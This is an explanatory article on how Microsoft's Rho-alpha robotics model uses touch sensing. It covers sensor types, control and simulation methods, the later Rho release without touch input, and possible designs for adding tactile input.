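# Tactile sensing in Microsoft's Rho-alpha robotics model

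## What Microsoft announced and what robot touch means

Rho-alpha is an AI model from Microsoft Research that moves two-armed robots in response to written instructions. It uses camera images and, unlike most models of its kind, readings from touch sensors on the robot's grippers. Microsoft Research announced it on 21 January 2026 in *Advancing AI for the physical world* (2026), a web article with short videos of robots at work. Rho-alpha is Microsoft's first robotics model derived from Phi, the company's series of compact vision-language models (models that take images and text and answer in text).

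Rho-alpha performs bimanual manipulation, the handling of objects with two coordinated arms. An operator gives an instruction such as "Pull out the red wire", and the model produces the control signals. Microsoft's January announcement briefly states that Rho-alpha "adds tactile sensing" and that the company had "efforts underway to accommodate modalities such as force", which was not yet part of the model.

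Microsoft Research was testing Rho-alpha on dual-arm setups and humanoid robots at the time. Organisations could apply to a Research Early Access Program to try it on their own machines, with wider access planned later through Microsoft Foundry, the company's platform for AI models. Microsoft also promised a technical description "in the coming months". In the announcement, it did not give success rates, name a touch sensor or explain how the touch signal reaches the arms. According to comments by Andrey Kolobov, a research manager at Microsoft Research, in TechTalks' *Microsoft's new Rho-alpha model brings tactile sensing to robotics*, the model handles manipulation only, so it cannot drive a robot's wheels or a humanoid's body, and most of its training data comes from two-finger grippers.

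Rho-alpha can be confused with Rho, a family of open-weights models that Microsoft Research released in September 2026. The Rho models take no touch input.

### From an instruction to a motor command

Rho-alpha is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Rho is also a VLA, and its technical report is a convenient guide to how VLAs work, though Rho-alpha may differ in the details.

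*Rho* (Bagaria, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a pretraining setup in which the model receives an instruction, such as to put a plug into the bottom socket, and up to three camera images, each shrunk to 256 by 256 pixels. A vision-language model, the large part of the system, processes the instruction and images together. It supplies the general knowledge of what plugs and sockets look like and what "bottom socket" refers to.

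A much smaller network, the action expert, then computes the motion. It receives the vision-language model's internal representation of the scene and the robot's measurement of its own position. It starts from random numbers and refines them in ten steps into an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements predicted together. In Rho's pretraining, a chunk covers about one second in at most 50 time steps. Each time step holds ten numbers per arm: three for where the hand should go, six for its orientation and one for the gripper opening.

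A low-level controller has to convert those numbers into motor currents. In the simplest scheme, position control, the controller compares each joint's target position with its actual position and drives the motor harder when the gap is larger. It can run through the whole chunk, or stop partway and let the model predict a new one from new images.

Chunks make motion smoother, but they can delay a robot's response to touch. Xiang, Wang and Yuan (2027), in *Tactile-Based Robotic Manipulation*, a review for an *Annual Review* journal, point out that a robot runs open-loop within each chunk, so nothing that happens before the next prediction can change the plan. If the plug catches on the rim of the socket a tenth of a second into a one-second chunk, and the controller executes the full chunk, the arm keeps pushing along the old path for another nine-tenths of a second, however good its touch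 sensors are.

### What the "+" stands for

Microsoft calls Rho-alpha a "VLA+", meaning that it adds further senses and ways of learning to an ordinary VLA. Turing Post describes an ordinary VLA as taking camera images, an instruction and often the robot's own state, such as its joint positions. Rho-alpha also takes touch. A later product page, Microsoft's *Rho-Alpha*, lists the model's senses as vision, proprioception (the robot's measurement of its own position) and touch, but not force.

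The learning part of the label was still a goal in January, when Microsoft Research wrote that it was "working toward" a model that improves during deployment from people's corrections. The Robot Report's *Microsoft Research reveals Rho-alpha vision-language-action model for robots* (2026), published the same day, said the model could already do this, and Microsoft's product page now also describes this ability in the present tense. Press coverage similarly overstated the model's sense of touch.

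Kolobov told TechTalks that the tactile signal skips the vision-language model and goes straight into the action expert. It arrives as a continuous stream, "providing information on the currently applied forces at the gripper fingertips". This route is meant to be faster, because the action expert is a small fraction of the whole model and a signal that enters there needs less processing than one that passes through the vision-language model first. Kolobov also described a long-term goal of running the action expert, or part of it, at a significantly higher rate on touch and proprioception than on images and language. This suggests that Rho-alpha did not yet work that way.

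### Touch, force and proprioception

A robot can sense its own body and what it is pressing against in three ways, which differ in what the sensor measures and where it is located.

| Sense | What it measures | Where the sensor sits | Typical reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactile sensing | Contact at the gripping surface: where something presses, how the pressure spreads, whether the object is slipping | On the fingertips or finger pads | An image of a dented gel, or a grid of pressures |
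| Force sensing | The overall push, pull or twist on the robot | Usually at the wrist or inside the joints | Three forces and three torques at the wrist, or one torque per joint |
| Proprioception | The robot's own configuration | In the joints and the gripper | Joint angles, hand position, gripper opening |

When the plug's prongs land on the plastic beside the slot, a wrist sensor registers a push back along the arm and perhaps a twist. The fingertip sensors register the plug tilting or sliding between the fingers, which the wrist sensor detects only indirectly. Proprioception shows that the hand has stopped a few millimetres short of its target. Each reading gives partial information about the same event, and a robot with only one of them can sometimes infer the others. When a robot has no force sensor, for instance, engineers estimate outside forces from signals that include shortfalls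 in joint position, according to *Learning Physical Interaction* (Shan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 53 robot-learning systems that use touch or force.

Researchers do not all use the table's terms in the same way. Xiang and colleagues count a force sensor at the wrist as a kind of tactile sensor. Shan and colleagues separate the two, defining force as the global load on the robot and touch as the local detail of a contact, and Microsoft's wording follows the same division. Kolobov's phrase about forces at the fingertips has elements of both. Most likely, Rho-alpha gets some measure of how hard each fingertip is pressing and the "force" still to come means the load at the wrist or in the joints, but Microsoft did not specify this in the announcement.

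### The main kinds of tactile sensor

Every tactile sensor has a soft part that deforms on contact and a way to turn that deformation into an electrical signal. The sensor measures only the deformation, and software infers the contact from it.

The sensors that capture the most detail have a small camera inside the fingertip that films the back of a soft gel. When the gripper closes on a key, the key's teeth push into the gel and the camera records their shape. The output is an ordinary image, so a neural network for images can process it, and calibration can convert it into a map of depth or force. Some versions have dots printed on the gel, which shift sideways when the object drags on the surface. The camera makes these sensors bulky, and much design work has gone into shrinking them. *DIGIT*, by Lambeta, Chou and colleagues, presents a cheap sensor of this type that is small enough for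 a robot hand.

Other sensors are arrays, which are grids of separate sensing cells under a soft skin. In a resistive cell, pressure changes the electrical resistance of the material. In a capacitive cell, pressure squeezes two conducting layers closer together, which changes how much charge they hold. Xiang and colleagues say arrays usually have 4 to 100 cells spaced several millimetres apart. The output is a small table of pressures, which can show the rough outline of a contact but is too coarse for texture or exact shape. It takes far less computation to process than an image.

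Magnetic sensors have magnetic material in the soft skin and a magnetic-field sensor beneath it. Pressing or dragging the skin shifts the field, and the direction of the shift distinguishes a straight push from a sideways pull. The sideways force, called shear, is the measurement a robot most needs to anticipate a slip. In the textbook friction model, an object starts to slide once the sideways force exceeds the squeezing force times a friction coefficient. With a coefficient of 0.5, a finger that squeezes with 4 N can resist up to 2 N of sideways pull. A sensor that measures only the squeezing force misses the sideways force needed for this comparison, though software can also infer slip from vibration or tiny movements of the object.

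How far other people's results apply to Rho-alpha depends partly on which kind of sensor its grippers carry. Xiang and colleagues report that a model developed for one sensor often transfers poorly to another because the signals differ so much in form and quality. An experiment with gel cameras is therefore only weak evidence about a gripper with a pressure array, and vice versa.

### Why contact is hard to see

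Touch sensing is useful because cameras, which could in principle replace it, tend to fail at the moment of contact. The fingers cover the part of the object they hold, and the object covers the place where it is going. A plug, for example, hides the slots of the socket just as the prongs reach them. A camera on the wrist is closer, but the gripper blocks its view too.

Even a clear view says little about force. A hard plastic plug looks the same under 1 N of pressure as under 5 N. And a very small movement separates the two, as a common type of low-level controller makes easy to calculate. Impedance control makes the arm behave like a spring that pulls the hand toward a target position. When hand and target are both at rest, the force is

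F = K × Δx

where K is the stiffness of the spring in newtons per metre and Δx is the distance between the target and where the hand actually is. (The full equation in *Learning Physical Interaction* has further terms for damping and inertia, which vanish when nothing moves.)

To press on a surface, the robot aims at a point behind it. Suppose the stiffness is 1,000 N/m and the target lies 3 mm beyond a hard surface. The surface stops the hand, the imaginary spring stays stretched by 3 mm, and the hand presses with 1,000 × 0.003 = 3 N, roughly the weight of a 300-gram object. If the robot's estimate of the surface's position is wrong by up to 2 mm in either direction, the stretch could be anywhere from 1 to 5 mm and the force from 1 to 5 N. These figures are illustrative and do not come from Microsoft's robots, but an error of 2 mm is easy to make. If a 256-pixel-wide image, the size Rho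 uses, spans half a metre of table, each pixel covers about 2 mm.

With a softer spring of 200 N/m, the same 2 mm error changes the force by only 0.4 N, but the arm is easier to push off course. A 3 N snag would move the hand 15 mm from its target, too far to get a plug into its socket, compared with 3 mm for the stiffer spring. Plain position control resists displacement as firmly as it can, so it acts like a very stiff spring, and a small position error produces a large force. According to the survey, the UR5e, the arm in Microsoft's plug and toolbox videos, has a position-control interface and a built-in force sensor that developers can use to add some give. Microsoft did not say in the announcement which controller it used.

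Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) state in *Tabero*, a benchmark for gentle handling, that vision alone cannot regulate contact forces. The arithmetic above supports this claim for stiff arms and hard objects. Soft objects such as a sponge or a towel absorb much of the error, so a camera may work well enough for them.

### Touch as an input and force as a target

In January, Microsoft said only that the model receives touch input. Several outlets went further. The newsletter Ready for Tomorrow wrote that with touch "a robot can adjust its grip if something slips". TechPlugged's *Microsoft moves physical AI beyond the factory floor* described a robot that needs to feel the resistance and the "click" of a connector. eWEEK's *Microsoft Debuts Rho-alpha Robotics Model for Next Phase of 'Physical AI'* called touch a "significant technical leap", on the grounds that plug insertion and gripping unfamiliar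 objects often depend on it. TechTalks wrote that the robot reacts to resistance "instantly", though Kolobov says in the same article that a faster action expert is a long-term goal.

Most of these are fair descriptions of what touch is good for, but they apply to Rho-alpha only if the model regulates force, meaning that it holds a push or grip at a target level and corrects when the level drifts. To do that, a system needs a sensor, a target level, a way to act on the difference between the target and the measured force, and a control loop fast enough to correct it before the plug bends or the cup drops. *Tabero*, by Wu and colleagues, aims to do this by separating force control from position control and closing the loop on touch 20 times a second. Microsoft described nothing comparable in January.

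A touch input also doesn't usually come with a force output. *Learning Physical Interaction* lists the outputs of thirteen VLA systems that make some use of touch or force. Two of them, Tactile-VLA and ForceVLA2, output a reference force, which is the level of force the low-level controller aims for. The other eleven output movements, much as a VLA without touch does, and none of the thirteen outputs a stiffness.

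A model that outputs only movements can still influence force, which is the best argument for the press's interpretation. In the spring example, if the fingertip sensor measures 1 N where the training demonstrations had 3 N, the model could set its next target 2 mm deeper to restore the force. Some of the systems that Xiang and colleagues review work this way, using position targets that already take force into account. Rho-alpha may have learned something similar from its training data. If so, it corrects force only as often as it produces a new action chunk, and detecting this would require measuring contact forces or running a trial with the touch input switched off.

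A model can also receive touch data and make little use of it. Xiang and colleagues cite seven papers in which simple ways of adding touch to a robot policy often did not improve it. They also describe training methods that deliberately hide or blur the camera images, because policies otherwise tend not to use the tactile signal.

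## How Rho-alpha was trained to use touch

Microsoft trained Rho-alpha jointly on recordings of physical and simulated robots performing tasks and on web-scale sets of questions and answers about images. Microsoft Research calls this co-training and credits it for the model's "tactile-aware behaviors". The physical recordings came from commercial and openly available datasets. Microsoft generated the simulated ones with reinforcement learning in Isaac Sim, NVIDIA's robot simulator.

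The image questions help the model keep its knowledge of objects and language, but they contain no touch data, so it can learn what touch readings mean only from recordings that include them. For example, if in many demonstrations a plug catches on the rim of a socket, the fingertip pressure jumps, and the hand backs off by 2 mm, a model trained to reproduce the hand's movements can learn to back off when the pressure jumps. Microsoft did not state how many of Rho-alpha's recordings include touch, or in what proportions it mixed the three kinds of training material.

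### Why tactile data is scarce

Microsoft Research presented simulation as a way to address a general shortage of robot data, "especially data containing tactile feedback". In their September report, Bagaria and colleagues blame the shortage on the lack of standard sensor technology, the sensors' technical shortcomings and the small number of robots that carry them.

The web has billions of photographs and videos, but they can't supply the missing tactile data. A video of someone plugging in a lamp, for example, doesn't record how hard the fingers press. Someone has to collect tactile data deliberately, using hardware fitted with sensors and usually with a person steering the robot. Abhishek Gupta, a University of Washington professor who works with Microsoft on simulated data, said in the January announcement that such steering is impractical or impossible in many settings.

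The recordings that do exist are also hard to pool, because gel cameras and pressure arrays produce such different signals and the field has not settled on one design. ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, wrote in July that optical, magnetic and resistive sensors were all still in contention. Signals can differ even between two sensors of the same design. *TacSL* (Akinola, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows two gel sensors on a single gripper whose images differ visibly in colour. The gel also wears out, and a replacement may be softer or stiffer.

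Larger collections of real touch recordings, such as FTP-1, appeared only after Rho-alpha was announced. But a simulator already computes where objects touch, so it can attach a touch reading to every demonstration it generates.

### Generating demonstrations by reinforcement learning

Microsoft described its simulation pipeline in one sentence, as a "multistage process based on reinforcement learning". OmniReset, a method published in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Westenbroek et al., 2026), closely fits that description. Researchers at the University of Washington, NVIDIA and Microsoft Research developed it, including Gupta and Microsoft's Andrey Kolobov. Microsoft has not confirmed that it used OmniReset for the January model. It has confirmed generating simulated data with a similar method only for the later Rho models (Bagaria et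 al.).

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a score and gradually favours the actions that score well. This works badly for tasks like inserting a peg, because a robot that starts with random movements will almost never pick up the peg and get it into the hole. It then has no success to learn from. OmniReset gets around this by starting many of the attempts partway through the task:

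1. An engineer specifies the object to move, its goal positions and the area in which the robot may work.
2. Software computes 1,000 feasible grasps on the object. It also creates partly finished assemblies by placing the object at its goal and knocking it loose with small random forces.
3. From these it builds four sets of starting states. The gripper may be away from the object, right beside it, holding it in the air, or touching it near the goal. The software discards states that are physically impossible.
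4. A standard learning algorithm runs many simulated robots in parallel, each from a randomly chosen starting state. Every task uses the same scoring formula, which rewards success and progress towards it and penalises jerky or unsafe motion.
5. The resulting expert relies on exact object positions, which a simulator can supply and a real robot usually can't. So the researchers run the expert 80,000 times with simulated cameras switched on, and train a second policy to reproduce its actions from the images.

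The robots learn the task roughly backwards, succeeding first from states near the goal and then from earlier and earlier ones. Some of the resulting behaviour is inventive. When screwing a leg into a table, for example, the robot first presses the leg against the tabletop to get a better grip.

For a model like Rho-alpha, the useful product is the recordings from the fifth step, which can go into the training mixture alongside human demonstrations. Yin and colleagues tested the quality of the recordings by running the second policy on a real arm without further training.

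| Success rate | Peg insertion | Table leg | Drawer insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with exact positions, simulation | 95.0% | 93.9% | 89.6% |
| Camera policy, simulation | 55.5% | 43.7% | 84.0% |
| Camera policy, real robot | 85.4% | 56.4% | 15.4% |
| Camera policy, real robot, first attempt only | 22.0% | 43.6% | 5.8% |
| Policy trained on 100 real demonstrations, real robot | 2.4% | 1.8% | 1.9% |

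The policy in the last row learned from 100 demonstrations, while the camera policy learned from 80,000. Simulation's large advantage in that row is therefore evidence that it is a practical way to get a lot of data, but we can infer little from it about the value of one simulated demonstration against one real one. Success in simulation also predicted success on the robot poorly. The drawer policy fell from 84% in simulation to 15% on the robot, while the peg policy did better on the real arm than in the simulator.

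In about three quarters of the successful real-world peg trials, the robot had dropped the peg and picked it up again. Touch might have saved some of those failed first attempts, but the experiment can't show whether it would have, because OmniReset as published uses no tactile signal. The expert's inputs are positions, and the second policy's are three camera views. Yin and colleagues also used a single arm and leave open whether the method extends to two. To get touch data for a two-armed model from a pipeline like this, Microsoft would have had to add a simulated touch sensor, and it has not published how it did so.

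Because this kind of expert has the socket's exact position, it doesn't need to find the socket by touch. Its recordings may include plenty of recoveries from bad grasps, but they are less likely to include deliberate searches by touch, which a robot with uncertain vision would need.

### Simulating a touch sensor

*TacSL* is a software library that adds gel-camera sensors to NVIDIA's simulator. Microsoft has not said that Rho-alpha's training used it, though Bagaria and colleagues cite it, along with OmniReset, as a tool that could help bring touch to future Rho models.

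A faithful simulation of soft gel divides it into many small elements and computes how each one deforms, which is usually too slow for reinforcement learning. Akinola and colleagues take a shortcut. They treat the gel and the object as rigid shapes but let them overlap slightly, and use the overlap as a stand-in for the dent. The force at each contact point is that of a spring and a damper:

f = max(κδ + cv, 0)

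Here δ is the depth of the overlap, v is how fast it grows, κ is the gel's stiffness and c is its damping. The max keeps the gel from pulling on the object. With a stiffness of 200 N/m and an object at rest 1 mm into the gel, the force at that point is 200 × 0.001 = 0.2 N.

The library can turn this contact into two kinds of reading, one of which is an image. To make the image, it places a virtual camera inside the fingertip and renders the depth of the object pressing in. It then uses a look-up table, calibrated in advance, to convert each depth image into the colours that a real gel sensor would show. This avoids simulating the coloured lights and the optics of the gel.

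To make a force field, the library spreads measuring points over the fingertip and computes a pressing force and a sideways force at each. The sideways force is

sideways force = min(k × s, μ × N)

where s is the sliding speed, k is a friction stiffness, μ is the coefficient of friction and N is the pressing force. The second term is the slip limit from the textbook friction model. The first term makes the sideways force zero when nothing is sliding, whereas a real gel can stretch sideways under a load that it holds perfectly still. A policy that relies on shear to anticipate a slip could therefore learn something slightly wrong from this formula.

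The shortcut makes simulation faster. With 512 simulated robots running in parallel on one graphics processor, *TacSL* produces 1,631 tactile images a second, compared with about 7 for an earlier simulator on a single processor core. At those rates, a million images take about 10 minutes instead of 38 hours. Some of the gain comes from the difference in hardware.

Akinola and colleagues also tested whether simulated touch helps a robot insert a peg that sits at an unknown angle in its gripper. Each policy received the arm's position and a noisy estimate of the socket's position. Of their three training methods, imitating fixed recordings is probably closest to how Rho-alpha uses simulated data. With that method, the policy succeeded 8.7% of the time with no further input, 82.0% with tactile images and 93.6% with a wrist camera. With both, it succeeded 94.1% of the time, half a percentage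 point more than with the camera alone. Under the other two methods, adding touch to the wrist camera lowered the success rate by four to five percentage points.

This suggests that Microsoft's simulated demonstrations are more likely to teach Rho-alpha to use touch if they include cases where the cameras can't see enough, such as when a socket is hidden or the grip is hard to see. Microsoft has not described its simulated tasks in enough detail to tell whether they include such cases.

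### From simulated touch to a real sensor

Real tactile sensors vary in their lighting, camera position and gel, unlike a simulated sensor, which is always the same. To measure the effect of this variation, Akinola and colleagues trained a policy to stand a peg upright on a flat surface, using tactile images from one calibrated simulated sensor. On a real robot with different sensors, it succeeded in 27.2% of 81 trials. They trained another policy on images that they had randomly shifted, zoomed and recoloured, so that it could not depend on the exact look of any one sensor. It succeeded in 87.7% of trials. Giving the policy the difference between the current image and an image of the untouched gel raised the figure to 91.4%.

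The researchers treated stiffness similarly. They placed known weights on a real sensor and adjusted the simulated gel until its dents covered about the same area as the real ones. A stiffness of 200 N/m worked for weights with a narrow base, and 300 N/m worked for those with a wider base. Because no single value fitted both, they varied the stiffness between 150 and 350 N/m during training.

The full set of image changes made learning harder, and a standard reinforcement learning method failed to learn peg insertion from tactile images. The method worked once the researchers reused part of an expert agent that had already learned the task from exact positions. A policy trained with image randomisation inserted a real peg in 67 of 81 trials, although the fit was loose, with a socket 5 mm wider than the peg.

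Kolobov told TechTalks that Microsoft does not rely on a close match between simulation and reality, and that it does "only conventional data augmentation", a general term for random changes to training inputs. The simulated data is meant to give the model "a rough prior idea of what tactile and force feedback looks like". This is a more modest claim than the one in the January announcement, in which an NVIDIA executive called the simulated datasets "physically accurate". It is also more plausible, because Rho-alpha trains on physical recordings too, so the simulation does not have to reproduce every detail of the sensor. TechTalks adds that the model needs much less real data for fine-tuning as a result, but gives no figures.

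The *TacSL* results support this approach if Rho-alpha uses gel cameras. But Kolobov described the touch signal as forces at the fingertips, which sounds more like a force field or a pressure array. Akinola and colleagues moved only their image-based policies to a real robot. Shifting colours doesn't help with a pressure sensor, whose errors are more likely to be drifting readings or cells that respond unequally to the same push.

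Other researchers have made simulated pressure sensors work on two-armed robots. In *VT-Refine*, Huang, Fox and colleagues used reinforcement learning to refine an assembly policy in a simulated copy of the robot's setup, and the policy then performed better on the real robot. They chose resistive sensors that measure only force perpendicular to the surface, partly because a simulator can model that signal realistically. *TacCoRL*, by Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), is even closer to Microsoft's approach. It adds touch to an existing VLA through co-training on simulated and real data, followed by reinforcement learning in simulation, and does not require large-scale pretraining on touch. Microsoft's approach is therefore workable in principle, but how well it worked for Rho-alpha depends on details the company has not disclosed.

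### What Microsoft has not disclosed

Kolobov's interview remains the most informative public source on the design of Rho-alpha's sense of touch. It establishes where the tactile signal enters the network but doesn't answer most other questions about the design.

| Design detail | What is public | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | It provides information on forces at the fingertips | The type, the maker and the number of measuring points |
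| Encoding | The signal is continuous, and the model does not convert it into tokens | Whether it passes through its own neural network first, and whether the model receives one reading or a short history |
| Entry point | The action expert, where it joins the image, text and position data | How the action expert combines them |
| Sampling rate | Nothing | How often the sensor takes a reading, and how often the model uses one |
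| Amount of tactile data | Nothing | The hours of recordings, and the split between real and simulated |

The sampling rate limits which events the model can detect. If it received only the latest reading once a second, it could miss a slip that lasted a tenth of a second. A short history of readings would include the slip, but the model could still respond late.

Microsoft's recordings of physical robots came from commercial and open datasets. Few robots carry touch sensors, so most of those recordings probably had no touch readings. If so, Rho-alpha learned about touch mainly from simulation, plus whatever Microsoft recorded on its own sensor-equipped arms. Microsoft would also have needed a way to train on recordings without touch data, for instance by filling the gap with zeros and marking it as empty. The company has not explained how it handled this.

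Later publications add little detail, and Microsoft's product page for Rho-alpha gives no design details at all. The contributor notes in the September 2026 report on the Rho models credit Tess Hellebrekers, a Microsoft researcher, with setting up tactile hardware on one of the company's two-armed robots and trying several ways of adding touch to Rho. According to the notes, the report does not describe those methods.

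## The September 2026 Rho release, which has no touch input

Microsoft Research published far more about Rho than about Rho-alpha, including a full technical report, the trained weights and code for adapting them. Bagaria and colleagues released four versions of the model, none of which takes touch as an input. Rho-base is the general version, and Rho-YAM-Box, Rho-UR-AI-Trainer and Rho-FR3-Duo are copies of it trained further, each on one kind of two-armed robot. The YAM Box is common in research labs, the UR AI Trainer, built on two UR5e arms, is becoming an industrial standard, and the FR3 Duo is used in both labs and industry.

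Open weights let anyone download the trained model and continue training it on their own robot. Microsoft expects users to do this, because VLAs still rarely succeed at a new task in a new place without further training. The release includes the recordings for one set of test tasks but not the proprietary part of the training data.

### From camera images to a chunk of motion

Rho has 5.22 billion parameters, the numbers that a neural network adjusts during training. Of these, 4.68 billion belong to its vision-language model, or backbone, which Microsoft derived from a larger Phi model. The other 542 million belong to the action expert.

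The backbone cuts each camera image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels. A 256-by-256-pixel image gives 256 squares, so three cameras give 768 squares. A vision encoder turns each square into a list of numbers, and a small projector converts that list into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the squares and the words of the instruction as one sequence.

The language model has 32 layers, but Rho takes its output after the fourteenth, and every layer of the action expert uses that output. Bagaria and colleagues tried connecting different layers of the expert to different layers of the backbone. On RoboEval, a set of eight simulated two-armed tasks, this lowered the success rate from 67.3% to 60.5%. The simpler design also saves memory, and the backbone needs to run only once per prediction.

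The action expert turns random noise into a chunk of movements by a method known as flow matching. To train it, the researchers take a recorded chunk and mix it with noise:

x_t = tε + (1 − t)a

Here a is the recorded chunk, ε is a set of random numbers of the same size, and t is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the share of noise. The mixture x_t goes from the recorded movement at t = 0 to pure noise at t = 1. The expert is trained to predict ε − a from x_t, t, the robot's state and the backbone's output, by reducing the squared error.

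On a working robot there is no recorded movement, so the expert starts from pure noise at t = 1 and takes ten steps towards t = 0:

x_new = x_old − 0.1 × v

where v is its current prediction of ε − a. Suppose that one number in the chunk should be 0.2 and that its noise happens to start at 1.2. The correct prediction is 1.0, so each step subtracts 0.1 and the number reaches 0.2 after ten steps. Software then converts it into a distance for the hand.

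A single step can produce a bad movement because the starting noise may be compatible with several good ones, such as passing a cup on the left or on the right. A network trained on squared error predicts the average of the two, which leads into the cup. With smaller steps, the chunk can drift towards one side, and later predictions then favour that side.

In the pretraining configuration, the robot carries out 25 of the chunk's 50 time steps before Rho predicts a new chunk. The YAM Box and FR3 Duo run at 30 commands a second, so 25 steps would take about 0.8 seconds. Users can choose a shorter interval, or have Rho compute the next chunk while the arm is still moving.

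The FR3 Duo and UR AI Trainer follow Rho's targets with impedance control, so the target also affects how hard a hand presses. Rho does not output a force or a stiffness.

### What goes into the model

Bagaria and colleagues list every signal that the action expert receives, directly or through the backbone.

| Signal | Form | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Camera images | Up to three colour images, 256 squares each | Backbone |
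| Instruction | Text | Backbone |
| Robot state (proprioception) | One list of up to 32 numbers | Action expert, as a single token |
| Unfinished action chunk | Up to 50 time steps of 32 numbers | Action expert, one token per time step |
| Share of noise, t | One number | Every layer of the action expert |

A token is one item in the sequence that such a network processes. Neither the list nor the inputs for the later training stages include a touch or force signal. For finetuning, in which the model learns a particular task, Bagaria and colleagues specify three camera views, language and proprioception. They describe the arms, grippers and cameras of all three robots and mention no fingertip sensors. But at least one of the robots had some, since Tess Hellebrekers set up tactile hardware on the UR AI Trainer, according to the contributor notes.

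Rho has to infer contact mainly from the images, because its listed inputs include the robot's current state but not the previous target. With that target, proprioception could partly make up for the missing force signal, since the gap between a hand's target and its actual position indicates the force.

Rho handles a fair amount of contact without touch input. On the FR3 Duo, it put test tubes into a rack in 63% of 30 trials and stacked tumblers in 70%. Both figures are at least 30 percentage points above the better of two rival VLAs finetuned on the same demonstrations. All three models did better at taking the tubes out and unstacking the tumblers, which require less exact alignment. Rho completed 86% of the stages of tumbler stacking on average, which suggests that many failed attempts got as far as the final placement. Touch input, a better camera view or more demonstrations might help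 with that step.

Touch sensing could also help reduce slips. In the simulated RoboEval tasks, Rho and three rival models each averaged about one slip for every two attempts. Slips were most frequent when closing the flaps of a box, at 1.4 per attempt. Rho had the highest overall success rate of the four, so its advantage must come mostly from something other than a more secure grip.

### Why Microsoft left touch for later

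Bagaria and colleagues discuss touch among the limitations and future work, after two other open questions: how well Rho handles varied wording, and how well it works when a larger model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, directs it. They say touch has been adopted slowly because data is scarce, and that data is scarce because of the sensors.

They consider conditions for adding touch better now because more robots have humanoid hands instead of simple grippers, and touch data is easier to find or simulate. They write that adapting Rho to touch has "great potential" to make it more robust and dexterous, but they do not name a sensor, a method or a date.

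The purpose of the September release probably explains its lack of touch input better than these reasons do. Microsoft wanted models for common two-armed robots, and most owners of such robots have no fingertip sensors, so a touch input would go unused. The reasons above are convincing for the field as a whole, but they do not explain the change since January, when Microsoft announced a model with touch despite the same obstacles.

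Hellebrekers's touch experiments on Rho could settle the matter, but Microsoft's report does not include the results. The experiments may have shown no benefit from touch, or they may be unfinished or intended for a separate paper.

### Practice on one robot before learning a task

Bagaria and colleagues put the most emphasis on embodiment midtraining, a training stage between general pretraining and finetuning. In this stage, they train Rho-base on several hundred hours of recordings of one kind of robot doing many tasks. For the UR AI Trainer, they used about 260 hours of demonstrations from 28 families of tasks, plus about 36 hours from simulation.

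That is roughly nine hours per family, generally too little to master a long and precise task. The model is meant to learn how this robot moves, how far it can reach and how the table looks through its cameras, so that finetuning can focus on the task.

The main test used RoboTwin 2.0, a simulator with demonstrations of 50 tasks. The researchers midtrained Rho-base on 45 of the tasks, using a simulated pair of UR5e arms, and held back five, including hanging a mug and stacking three bowls. They then finetuned both the midtrained model and the original Rho-base on those five tasks, with varying amounts of data and the same number of training steps.

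The midtrained model did as well with 25% of the finetuning data (about 690 demonstrations) as Rho-base did with 50% (1,375). With 12.5% of the data, it did 30% better than Rho-base, and the advantage shrank as the data increased. Midtraining also helped on a physical FR3 Duo, where two passes through the midtraining data raised successful plug insertions from 18 to 26 out of 30 trials.

The claim that midtraining halves the data covers only the finetuning data. Midtraining itself used about 23,000 simulated demonstrations. In the comparison above, it saved about 140 demonstrations per task, so a lab that had to collect all 23,000 would need more than 160 tasks before the savings exceeded the demonstrations it collected. Owners of the three supported robots can skip this work because Microsoft has already done the midtraining. Someone who adds touch sensors to one of those robots would still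 have to do part of it, because the released versions have never received touch input.

Rho can also learn from corrections after finetuning. A person watches the robot and, when it goes wrong, steers it with a SpaceMouse, a hand controller that moves in three dimensions. Software then runs the action expert's ten steps backwards to find the starting noise that would have produced the corrected movement. A small extra network learns to supply such noise in place of random numbers, while the rest of Rho stays fixed.

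Fifteen such episodes raised success at a test-tube task from 9 to 21 of 30 trials. The researchers chose difficult starting positions and collected the corrections from those same positions, so the test measures how quickly Rho can fix a known weakness. The method is also limited to movements that the fixed action expert can already generate.

### Where touch could enter Rho

Bagaria and colleagues do not propose a design for adding touch, but their published dimensions can be used to estimate what different designs would require. The estimates below are inferences and do not describe Microsoft's plans.

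The easiest place to add touch input is the list of numbers that describes the robot's state. The list has room for 32 numbers, and if the state uses the same ten numbers per arm as the actions do, a two-armed robot fills 20. The remaining 12 places could hold three force components for each of four fingertips or six readings from a force sensor at each wrist, but not both.

Most pressure arrays would not fit either. Even an array of four cells on each fingertip needs 16 numbers. Software could compress the readings, but it might discard the detail that makes an array useful. The extra computation would be negligible, but the model would still need training on touch data, because the unused places have so far contained only padding.

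Gel cameras produce images, so an engineer could feed their output to the backbone like ordinary camera views. Rho's vision encoder turns each image into at least 256 visual tokens. Four fingertip images would add at least 1,024 tokens to the 768 from the three ordinary cameras, more than doubling the number the backbone has to process. Tiling the four into one image of 256 by 256 pixels would add only 256 tokens but shrink each fingertip image to 128 by 128 pixels.

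The backbone could relate touch directly to words and objects, which would help with an instruction such as "press until it clicks". But it learned from photographs, charts and screenshots, which look nothing like images of a dented gel. In pretraining and midtraining, the learning rate of Rho's backbone is also a hundredth of the action expert's, to protect the backbone's existing knowledge. It might therefore need a lot of touch data to make sense of tactile images.

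A third possibility is to give touch its own tokens in the action expert. The expert's sequence has one token for the state and up to 50 for the action chunk, so adding one for each of four fingertips would raise the maximum from 51 to 55. A small new network would have to turn each sensor's output into a token, but it could accept a gel image, a pressure grid or a short history of readings. This option is also the closest match to Andrey Kolobov's description of Rho-alpha, in which touch goes straight to the action expert.

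In all of these designs, Rho would still take in touch only when it predicts a new chunk. With touch in the action expert, an engineer could shorten the wait by reusing the backbone's last output and rerunning only the expert with a new touch reading. The images would be slightly out of date, which matters little if the scene has barely changed. This would save less time than the expert's size suggests, because the expert must run ten steps in sequence for every chunk.

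For most sensors, separate tokens in the action expert look like the best compromise. Midtraining would be a sensible stage to introduce them because it already handles one robot at a time, so it could use one type of sensor. It also takes less hardware than pretraining. Microsoft used 48 NVIDIA B200 processors to pretrain Rho and eight to midtrain the FR3 Duo version.

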